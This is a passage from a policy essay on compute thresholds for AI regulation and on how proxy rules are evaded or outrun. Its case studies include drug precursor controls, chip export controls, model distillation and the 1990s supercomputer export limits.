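Here *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate the constants *k* and *b* from training runs. If *b* were 0.05, ten times as much compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11 percent. Even a small cut can matter, because models that predict text better also tend to do better at answering questions, writing programs and other tasks.

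The scaling laws are the main reason to take compute thresholds seriously. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer whose methods stay the same cannot use less compute without losing capability. But a developer might lower its model's score on a particular test without making the model much less capable.

Compute predicts a model's loss, loss predicts its capabilities, and capabilities predict risk, but Heim and Koessler acknowledge that none of these links is perfect. The first is the strongest. The second is less regular, because a small improvement in loss sometimes comes with a sudden jump in capabilities, and larger models have done worse on a few tasks. The third depends on much besides the model, including how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets can defend themselves.

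Errors accumulate along a chain like this. If each of the three correlations were 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and each quantity influenced only the next, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a proxy can be crude even when all three links are fairly strong.

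### What weakens the connection

As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, so models under a fixed compute threshold can become more capable over time. Even among models released on the same day, compute can be a poor guide to danger.

One reason is *distillation*, in which a developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability, but its operation count excludes the operations used to train the large one. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* gives the example of a distilled model that is nearly as capable as the original but took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. The EU could still apply its rules to that model on other grounds, such as its performance on tests.

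New York's original RAISE Act addressed this problem by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. An amendment in March 2026 removed the distillation clause and brought the law closer to California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law now covers a distilled model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations. This makes the law simpler for companies operating in both states, but it increases the number of capable models the law could miss.

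Post-training causes a similar problem. *Fine-tuning*, the most common kind, means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as the main training run, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Yet improvements made after the main run can raise a model's capabilities as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. If a model took 9 × 10^24 operations to train, fine-tuning might bring the total to 9.1 × 10^24, still below the EU threshold, while the improved model could perform like one trained with 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 operations.

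California and New York count the compute used for fine-tuning, and the preamble to the EU Act says the EU should too. Counting it will rarely change which models are covered if it adds only 1 percent, but it would matter more if developers came to use much more compute for post-training. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. They argue that the scaling laws describe that run, and that recounting after every modification would burden the many companies that adapt other developers' models. To allow for future improvements, they suggest lowering the threshold, perhaps by a factor of ten. In the invented example, this would mean moving from the middle threshold toward the low one, with fewer misses and more false alarms.

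A model can also become more useful without any further training. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) describes several ways this can happen. A user can have the model reason through a problem in steps, connect it to a search engine, or paste entire books into its instructions. A user who supplied specialized biological data this way could make the model more dangerous without adding to its training compute. Several models working together can also do things that none can do alone, and the laws Hooker examined had no rule on whether to add up their operations.

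Compute thresholds can also overstate a model's danger. Hooker compares two models trained with the same compute, one of which has learned to refuse harmful requests. A threshold treats them identically, although the model that refuses presents much less risk. Each added language also takes more compute, so a multilingual model may cross the threshold without being any better at planning an attack.

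The 2023 order's lower threshold for biology models shows both kinds of error. Hooker notes that the model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six but did not appear to be decidedly riskier than earlier models, so it was probably a false alarm. Another model, Galactica-120B, could work with biological sequences, but the lower threshold probably would not have applied to it because they were not the main part of its training data. If such a model were dangerous, it would be a miss.

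Heim and Koessler are unsure whether biology should have a compute threshold. Researchers have much less evidence of scaling laws for specialized biological tools, whose abilities depend more on the quality of their data, so compute is only weakly connected to what these tools can do. The tools also need so little compute that a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to a large number of laboratories and companies, which would be hard to supervise.

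### Using a threshold as a first filter

Hooker concludes from problems like these that current compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk." She argues that no government has explained why danger should begin at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. To choose a threshold, a legislature would need to predict which specific abilities will appear at a given scale. Researchers have a poor record of predicting this, although they can predict loss fairly well. Some known harms, such as toxic language and the leaking of private data, appear in models far below either threshold.

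She also cites many small models that outperform large ones. For instance, Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 percent as many parameters. These examples show clearly that a threshold based on parameter count would work badly, but they are weaker evidence against one based on training compute. Training compute also depends on how much text a model trains on, so a small model trained on more text can close some of the gap in compute. Some of the small models in her comparisons are also newer, so better methods explain part of their advantage.

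Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but they reject Hooker's conclusion because they think a threshold should serve only as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination. The results of that examination, not the operation count, would then decide which safety measures a developer must take. They compare this to American environmental rules under which a certain concentration of a contaminant triggers a fuller study of the risk. The general principle is that a crude proxy should trigger only duties that are cheap and reversible, with a more accurate measure used for any that are expensive or permanent.

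Compute has several advantages as a proxy. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. A company that rents out chips can help check the figure without seeing the developer's data or code. Training also costs more as compute rises, so a law that applies only above a compute threshold exempts most small developers. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and for a run of 10^25 about $7 million.

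Regulators can choose a compute threshold without predicting exactly where danger begins by setting it near the compute used to train the most advanced models. In mid-2024, those models had taken between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train. The EU threshold therefore covered the leading models of the time, while the US threshold covered only models larger than any that developers had officially reported. Regulators can use such a threshold to pick out models for examination because nobody has seen anything like them before. That is a sensible reason to ask for tests and reports, but a poor reason for a permanent ban, since it isn't evidence that the models are dangerous.

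We can use the 100 invented models to check how well the filter works. Suppose the government tests the 20 covered models, correctly identifying five of the six dangerous ones and clearing 13 of the 14 harmless ones. Strict limits then apply to only six models, and the number of harmless models among them falls from 14 to one. But the number of dangerous models that escape the limits rises from four to five, because the tests missed one and nobody tested the four below the threshold.

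Heim and Koessler have a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, but a weaker one to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous ones, because a filter cannot correct its own misses. They recommend that other laws deal with specialized models and with harms that do not depend on compute. The EU's power to single out models below its threshold would also help if officials learned about those models in time. The New York law's definition of a frontier model includes no such power and relies on the operation count alone to decide which general models to cover.

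To deal with some of these problems, Hooker proposes replacing the fixed number with a threshold that moves each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and combining compute with other measures in an index of risk. A moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but one set at the top 5 percent would cover five of every hundred new models whether none of the hundred were dangerous or 50 were. An index could be more accurate, but only if its other components track the danger better than compute does, and those components are likely to be harder to measure before training.

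In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish three kinds of threshold that a government or company could use. A *compute threshold* is easy to apply but gives little information about harm, so they assign it the same filtering role. A *capability threshold* describes something a model can do, such as usefully helping someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and they would use it as the main trigger for extra safety measures. A *risk threshold* states how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. Other industries already use risk thresholds. Under US aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

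In principle, a risk threshold is the best of the three because it refers to the danger itself, but the risk is hard to estimate. Aviation regulators can study many years of flights, while nobody has comparable records of catastrophes caused by AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. A government might decide how much extra risk of a successful biological attack it would tolerate, then work out which capabilities would push the risk past that level. They suggest using all three kinds of threshold together because those closer to the harm are harder to measure.

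California has largely adopted this approach but leaves much of the work to developers. Under SB 53, the operation count determines who must provide evidence, and large developers write their own frameworks for judging whether a model is dangerous. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes generating evidence about AI risks as one of the law's main aims. By that standard, a false alarm still has some value, because a report that a large model is harmless is also evidence. The law cannot produce similar evidence about models below the threshold.

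### How many models a threshold covers

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows quickly as developers spend more on computing and chips improve. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates this growth. The first model in its records to pass 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI used three sets of assumptions to project the size of the largest future training runs, the number of new models each year, and how training compute would be distributed among the smaller models.

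| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment levels off after current projects | About 10 | 61 |
| Recent trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms and spreads to more developers | About 80 | 528 |

The range is wide, but the count rises steeply even when investment levels off. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a separate forecast, projects 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 and 165 above the EU's threshold of 10^25. It also finds that the number grows by more each year.

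A regulator could face more work than these figures suggest. Epoch AI counts only models that are notable for reasons such as their performance, cost or number of users. When it made the projection, it knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23 operations, but only 156 were notable. It also counts versions of a model as one if they share the same main training run. For example, it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. A law that required a new report for each substantially modified version would produce more filings.

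Whether this growth means more false alarms depends on what the law is for. The EU Act is meant to cover models that match the most advanced ones. If recent trends continue, Epoch AI expects only 11 notable models released in 2030 to use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. Most of the models above 10^25 would then be far behind the leaders, so they would be false alarms by the Act's definition. New York's law is meant to prevent deaths and damage, and a model that can help kill 50 people is no less dangerous because a better one exists. Some of the models that pass 10^26 in 2030 may be able to do that despite being far behind the leaders, especially if better methods let developers get more capability from the same compute. The rising number of models above New York's threshold could therefore partly reflect an increase in danger.

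Epoch AI's projections are therefore a much better measure of a regulator's workload than of a threshold's accuracy. The workload still matters, because a threshold is only useful if someone carefully examines the models it selects. An office staffed to examine 20 models thoroughly would have to rush if it received 200, and would be more likely to miss the dangerous ones.

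## Predicting how people will get around the rule

Once a rule penalizes a proxy, people start changing the proxy, and they can often do so without changing what it stands for. For example, from 1696 English governments taxed houses by the number of their windows, because rich people's houses usually had more. Owners bricked up some windows, which lowered their tax without changing their wealth.

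Economists call this tendency *Goodhart's law*, after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments rely on them for control. A simple product shows how it happens:

$$\text{danger} = \text{amount of the proxy} \times \text{danger per unit of the proxy}$$

A rule reduces the amount of the proxy, but people may respond by using a larger share of it for the dangerous capability. If a law halved the number of chips developers could buy, and they doubled the share they used for dangerous models, the danger would stay the same. A threshold can be even easier to avoid. A developer planning a training run of just over 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25 and escape the duties in the California and New York laws. It would give up about 1 percent of its compute, which would make almost no difference to the model.

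*The governance misspecification problem* warns that officials may also come to treat controlling the proxy as an end in itself. For example, an agency might report a fall in data center permits as a success without checking whether any developer had built a less dangerous system.

To predict whether a rule will work, a legislature has to consider how the people restricted by the rule would respond. They might find a substitute for the restricted input, redesign a product so that the rule's wording no longer covers it, move somewhere the rule doesn't apply, or copy what someone not bound by the rule has already achieved.

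### Finding a substitute

Some of the best evidence on substitution comes from U.S. efforts to control methamphetamine. Police cannot easily find every laboratory that makes the drug, so since 1989 the federal government has regulated its *precursors*, the chemicals that producers turn into the drug. Several of these are also ingredients in cold medicines.

In May 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that appeared to provide more than half of the precursors that methamphetamine producers used nationwide. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used the shutdown to measure the effects of a successful attack on supply. These effects are usually hard to measure because enforcement changes gradually and often in response to drug use, so researchers cannot tell which caused which. The 1995 shortage was large and sudden and had a known cause, which let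 Dobkin and Nicosia compare drug prices, health and crime before and after it.

The price of methamphetamine immediately tripled, and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50 percent and admissions for drug treatment by 35 percent. Use of the drug among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

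Most of these effects did not last. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and drug arrests nearly returned to theirs within 18 months. Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia, who called the operation possibly the DEA's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major illegal drug. They credited the small number of suppliers and doubted that the approach would work as well against cocaine or heroin. Having few suppliers makes an input attractive to regulate, and it made this shortage severe, but producers still found other suppliers.

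The government spent the next decade closing gaps. The rules that took effect in August 1995 covered medicines whose only active ingredient was the main precursor, but exempted medicines that combined it with others. From October 1996 they covered these too. A year later the rules covered more ingredients but exempted small packages, and in 2001 the government lowered the amount that one customer could buy. By late 2006 shops had to keep the medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check each buyer's identification and write down their name.

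This history comes from *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024), a review of twelve studies by one research team. The studies cover 26 regulations in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Most of them strengthened an earlier rule, fixed a flaw in it, or covered a new chemical that producers had adopted in response to it.

The twelve studies are also the main evidence that precursor controls work. They found that new rules often raised prices and lowered purity, and that fewer people then needed hospital care or treatment. These effects also appeared for cocaine and heroin, though Dobkin and Nicosia had doubted that the DEA could repeat its success with those drugs. Most of the studies compared each trend with a similar one that the rule should not have affected, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation. But Giommoni notes that similar rules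 had very different effects, and that researchers sometimes expected effects too soon and neglected other possible causes of sudden market changes. The results are encouraging, but they do not establish how much the rules achieved.

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used differences in when states adopted rules for pharmacies to estimate that the rules cut the number of laboratories operating in a state by 36 percent. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied stricter laws that required a prescription. They too concluded that the laws could reduce the number of small laboratories, but they thought drug use would barely change because production might move out of state.

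Much methamphetamine production moved to Mexico, which became the main US supplier. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* reports that production within the United States fell by 56 percent from 2010 to 2015. Yet from 2007 to 2015, the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66, and purity rose from 56 percent to 92 percent, slightly higher than before the 1995 shutdown. Mexico had banned the main precursors in 2008, except for government-approved uses, so producers there evidently found substitutes as well.

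Counting American laboratories would have made the policy look successful even as the drug became cheaper and purer. Closing laboratories benefited their neighbors, and the 1995 operation kept many people out of hospital for a year or more. But restricting any one source of precursors failed to reduce drug use permanently, because producers could switch to another.

### Building to the letter of the rule

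Sometimes people don't need a substitute because they can keep doing almost the same thing in a form that the rule doesn't cover. The Soviet Union did this with the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, a missile that avoided the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit by coming down before completing an orbit.

Coming down early did not make the missile any less dangerous. Its orbital path avoided the American radars that watched for ordinary missiles, so the Soviet Union could have attacked with less warning. The United States ended this advantage by extending its warning systems to detect and track missiles on such paths. It did so before the 1979 agreement banned "fractional orbital missiles" by name, which is a reason not to rely on a single rule.

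A more recent example comes from the Netherlands, although newspapers and officials have given different accounts of it. In 2022 the Dutch government banned new "hyperscale" data centers outside two designated areas because they use so much land and electricity. In January 2026 the press reported that Microsoft would be the only tenant of three 85-meter towers in Amsterdam, where the grid operator had a waiting list of 591 customers. According to Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam*, the project escaped the ban because each tower had its own permit. A member of the lower house of the Dutch parliament called splitting the project this way a trick.

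The ban applies only to data centers with more than 10 hectares of built floor area *and* a grid connection of at least 70 megawatts. The responsible minister gave the size of the connections in a written answer, the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kostić en Teunissen* (2026), and a ministry memo, Directie Ruimtelijk Beleid's *Nota ter akkoord op beantwoording schriftelijke vragen* (2026), gives the total floor area.

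| | Built floor area | Grid connection | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban's two conditions | More than 10 hectares | 70 megawatts or more | Only if the project meets both |
| One tower | About 0.7 hectares | 33 megawatts | No |
| All three towers together | 2.2 hectares | 99 megawatts | No |

The case is better evidence of a badly drawn rule than of evasion. The ban would not have covered the towers even if they had been one building instead of several. The developer also applied for the building permit in December 2019, more than two years before the ban began, so it can't have designed them to avoid the ban.

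The flaw was that the rule covered only projects that met both conditions. Strain on the electricity grid depends on megawatts, and this project's connection is about 40 percent larger than the limit. Floor area is a poor proxy for that strain, because a developer can fit a lot of equipment into a small space. In February 2026 the Tweede Kamer's *Motie van het lid Grinwis c.s* (2026) asked the government to tighten the conditions, noting that a data center planned in Lelystad would escape them too. At the end of August the government was still considering how to do so.

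If the government drops the floor area condition, developers could get around the power limit by splitting a project into several buildings. Each of the three Amsterdam towers has less than half the power that the limit allows, so an official who assessed them separately would approve all of them. A limit based on power alone would need a clause defining when several buildings count as one.

### Moving somewhere else

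Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because it was short of land and energy. In the Asterisk essay against a national moratorium, Purser points out that construction in the region continued anyway. Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business have committed billions of dollars to projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Purser expects an American moratorium to likewise send developers to places with weaker environmental standards. The United States would also lose some of the influence it has over data centers on its territory.

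Singapore's pause could achieve its purpose even if every developer moved to Malaysia, because a data center there uses no land or electricity in Singapore. The pause would have failed if Singapore had wanted to limit the world's supply of computing, because a model trained in Malaysia can do the same harm as one trained in Singapore.

The *leakage* of a rule is the share of the restricted activity that reappears outside the rule's reach. It determines how much the rule reduces the activity overall:

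$$\text{net reduction} = \text{gross reduction} \times (1 - \text{leakage})$$

Suppose a country freezes data center construction, which stops 10 gigawatts of planned capacity. Over the next few years, developers build 9 gigawatts in neighboring countries, where they would have built 3 gigawatts without the freeze. The freeze caused the other 6 gigawatts, so leakage is 6 ÷ 10, or 60 percent, and the net reduction is 10 × (1 − 0.6), or 4 gigawatts.

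The 3 gigawatts make a large difference to the result. An analyst who blamed the freeze for all 9 gigawatts would calculate a leakage of 90 percent and a net reduction of only 1 gigawatt. But nobody can observe what developers would have built without the freeze. Purser does not estimate this for Singapore, and some of the projects nearby would surely have gone ahead regardless. For example, Purser cites a projection that capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 in five years, which Singapore's pause can hardly explain. The Singapore case shows that developers had other places to build, but not how large the leakage was.

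Leakage also grows with time, because developers need time to find land and electricity elsewhere. In the invented example, leakage might be close to zero in the first year, when the freeze has stopped 10 gigawatts and nobody has yet built a replacement. A policy could therefore succeed if it is only meant to delay development by a year, but would fail if it is meant to last a decade. The 1995 precursor shutdown similarly worked well for a few months but had almost no effect after 18 months.

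A net reduction of 4 gigawatts, or 40 percent, can also leave most of the danger in place. In the earlier example, a training run of 10^26 operations needed a site with 45 megawatts for 100 days. The 6 gigawatts that moved abroad could supply more than 130 such sites. The same would be true of computing that moved elsewhere because of the data center freezes some American governments considered or adopted in 2026.

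### Chip export controls

US controls on chip exports show how several of these responses can follow one another. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, began requiring a license to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. It wanted to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed to develop and run the most capable AI models, which could have military uses.

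Like the Dutch ban, the 2022 rule covered a product only if it met two conditions, so a product could escape by failing just one. A chip had to exceed both a limit on computing speed and a limit on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the data exchange on its A100 and H100 chips. It kept most of their speed at AI calculations and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800.

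A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on data exchange, which brought both chips under the rule. The Bureau waived its usual 30-day waiting period, so the change took effect in less than a week. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that if companies redesigned another chip around the limit, she would control it "the very next day".

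The chips that Nvidia had already sold stayed in China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, and in December 2026 CNBC reported that a Chinese satellite company had used 16 A800s to train a model that analyzes images. Nvidia replied that it has not sold any A800s since 2023, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. A control on new sales can take years to have its full effect, because buyers can keep using the chips they already have.

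Other chips reached China illegally. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of AI chips. A year later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026) reports that he described a "complicated and vast" supply chain with "sources of leakages" between the company and its customers. Huang said Nvidia had complied with the export rules. Nobody has published a reliable count of the smuggled chips, so their share of China's computing power is uncertain.

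A Chinese company can also rent advanced chips over the internet from a data center in another country. The White House says that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. This is also a form of relocation, but only the chips have to be abroad.

The Bureau tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or about twenty other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. At the speed and usage assumed earlier, 750 chips would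 need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit is far below what a developer would need to train a leading model.

The officials who drafted the rule expected people to try to avoid it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's computing over several linked sites. The minister's account of the Dutch ban mentions no equivalent provision. The BIS rule also applies when a data center takes on a Chinese customer after the chips have arrived. A Chinese company might still rent less than the limit from each of several unconnected data centers. It could use those chips to run finished models, but it would struggle to combine them for one large training run.

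The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Three of these five are the countries where Purser found that construction continued during and after Singapore's pause. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates as a sixth country with a new license requirement. The rule exempts many purchases by American companies.

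The government loosened one of the controls in January 2026, when it began to consider applications to sell China the H200, a more capable chip than the H800, case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced the change. Shipments to China of any such chip may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and buyers must screen the people who use the chips remotely. Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China by late February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Congress is considering two bills that would add controls, and The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that both have support from Republicans and Democrats.

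### Copying the result

Chinese developers can also make up for a shortage of chips by learning from American models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimated in December 2026 how much they depend on this. It compares them to a cyclist who is drafting, or riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind and keeping up takes much less effort.

The best-known way around the rule is distillation, or training a model on the American models' answers. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models. MiniMax collected roughly 13 million of them, concentrating on programming. A campaign by Alibaba that became public in September involved 151 million exchanges.

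A follower can also adopt efficient methods after the leader has shown that they work, instead of spending chips on experiments that fail. It can buy the same specialized training data a few months later at a much lower price. It may also learn from published research, departing employees or spies. A rule on chips does little to stop any of this, because copying an idea takes hardly any computing power.

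ChinaTalk's estimate starts from the difference in computing power. The top American developers have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, even after counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated from past trends that this advantage should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. But research by Epoch AI suggests that Chinese models have been only about seven months behind on average. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation has cut the 13-month lead by about 6.5 months, or half. ChinaTalk thinks the full benefit of following American developers is slightly larger, because it includes more than distillation. It concludes that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones.

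We can treat the months recovered through distillation as a kind of leakage. If the shortage of computing would delay Chinese developers by 13 months and distillation recovers half of that, the remaining delay is 13 × (1 − 0.5), or 6.5 months. This delay cannot all be credited to the export controls, because American companies also have more money to spend on chips and would probably have had more computing without any controls. The estimate of how much time distillation recovers also rests on little evidence, including some experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model.

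American companies are trying to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be collecting answers in bulk. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a fall of 90 to 99 percent in the data that distillers obtain. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. These measures work best when the reasoning is the valuable part of the output. When a model writes software, the customer must see the code, so a rival can run it to check that it works and then train on it. Chinese customers can also buy access through resellers who hide the customers' location. The copying of coding ability matters for safety because a model that writes software well may also be good at attacking computers and automating AI research.

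Copying makes followers depend on the leader, so a rule that slows the leader may slow them as well. ChinaTalk argues that if American developers held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer for something to copy, and the gap might hardly change. This is a good reply to the claim that a slower leader would lose its lead. The argument is weaker for a long slowdown, because a follower that caught up could continue with its own research even with nobody left to copy.

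### How long the chip controls have lasted

Four years after the first controls, Chinese developers are still behind and short of computing power. Anthropic argues that this shortage, not a lack of talent, holds them back. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and benefits from restrictions on them, so its view deserves some skepticism. Still, Chan gave a similar estimate of the gap in testimony to Congress in April 2026, saying that China's best models trailed American ones by several months or more.

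If the controls caused even part of that gap, they have worked for longer than the 1995 shutdown of precursor suppliers, whose effects mostly disappeared within 18 months. That would make sense, since drug producers only had to find another source of chemicals, while China would have to learn to manufacture some of the most complicated products in the world. The American government has also kept revising the controls as companies found ways around them. Even so, CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* predicts that China will reach advanced AI capability within a handful of years and eventually develop its own advanced chip manufacturing.

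A six-month delay is valuable for some purposes and almost useless for others. A joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3 was probably about six months behind American models in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Companies could use those months to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had an equally capable model. But Moonshot has published K3's weights, so anyone can download them. A government that wanted to keep those abilities away from criminals permanently would have gained only half a year.

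## Predicting how technology will outrun the rule

A proxy rule can stop working even if everyone obeys it. Ordinary products may improve until they exceed a limit that once covered only rare and dangerous ones, which makes the rule over-inclusive. Or people may learn to get the dangerous result from less of the restricted input, which makes it under-inclusive. A legislature therefore needs to estimate how fast the technology is changing and how long the rule will keep covering the right products.

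### The supercomputer limits

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is a set of U.S. limits on exports of fast computers, which help engineers design missiles and nuclear weapons. The White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) describes one aim of the limits as restricting the computing power that potential adversaries could acquire. Officials could not know what a foreign buyer would calculate, so they used a computer's speed as the proxy. They measured speed in *MTOPS* (millions of theoretical operations per second) and required a license to export computers faster than the limit to certain countries.

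From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan could buy any computer without a license, while Iran, Iraq and Libya could buy almost none. The changing limit mattered most for a tier of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Date of change | Limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
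| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 (now the same for military buyers) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| 2006 | A new measure replaced MTOPS |

*The governance misspecification problem* describes the limit as effective at first, but commercial computers soon reached it. The limit doubled almost nine times in the ten years before the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised it to 85,000.

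Even that pace was too slow. A 1997 law required the president to justify each increase to Congress, and some increases took months to come into force. According to Arms Control Today, the increase President Clinton announced in July 1999 took effect on January 23, 2000, and he announced the next on February 1. That one took effect in August, the same month he announced another, according to the magazine's *U.S. Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*.

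Officials chose each new limit by looking at the market. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, describes how they arrived at 28,000 MTOPS. The industry told them that eight-processor computers with a speed of 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available within months, so they set the limit slightly higher.

Computers of a given speed kept their military uses as the market for them grew. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on computers between 20,000 and 28,000. In 2001 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency concluded that a computer with an effective speed of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. A year later the limit was 19 times as high. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), defense officials admitted that the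 government had based the new limit on the market and on what it thought it could still control, rather than on military uses.

### How clusters defeated the limit

Faster computers forced the government to keep raising the limit, but the limit became nearly pointless when engineers learned in the late 1990s to link many cheap computers into a *cluster* that worked on one problem. Each computer was slow enough to export freely, yet by May 1999 people had built clusters from ordinary parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that the government set 15 months later. Clemson University and a research center in India each had a cluster.

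Clusters were cheap, so universities and companies had a good reason to build them regardless of export controls. Raising the limit could not account for clusters, because the rule measured one machine at a time. MTOPS had also become a bad measure of a single machine. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and did not account for how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in 1997 found that real performance could differ from the official figure by a factor of two.

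In January 2001 the White House conceded that there were "no meaningful or effective control measures for computer hardware" that dealt with these changes, as IT World Canada's *U.S. government throws in towel on computer export limits* reported. The government kept the limit anyway. The commerce secretary explained in 2002 that replacing MTOPS would require a change in the law. In 2006, new rules replaced MTOPS with a count of trillions of floating-point operations per second, weighted by the type of computer. According to *The governance misspecification problem*, the old controls had by then been badly misspecified for nearly seven years.

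Some evidence suggests that officials gave up on the limit too early. Experts at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because its operators had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would do automatically. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single fast computer, but the State Department disagreed. GAO also checked the claim that computers of 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available by early 2002, and found that only one of the ten companies the government had named was making such a model. The higher limit therefore let some countries buy machines they had struggled to build.

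The licensing system stopped few sales. In 2001 companies applied for 16 licenses to export computers of at least 85,000 MTOPS, and the government approved 15. The government was supposed to check afterward how buyers used their computers, but it had yet to do more than 700 of these checks in China. The limit probably made military computing slower and less convenient for some countries, which is much less than it was meant to do.

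A limit on training compute counts every operation in a training run, however many chips share the work, so clusters would not defeat it in the same way. Limits on individual chips are more vulnerable. *The governance misspecification problem* predicts that the current chip export controls will become over-inclusive as equivalent chips appear abroad, and under-inclusive as developers learn to train powerful models on chips that the controls don't cover.

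### When a new kind of product appears

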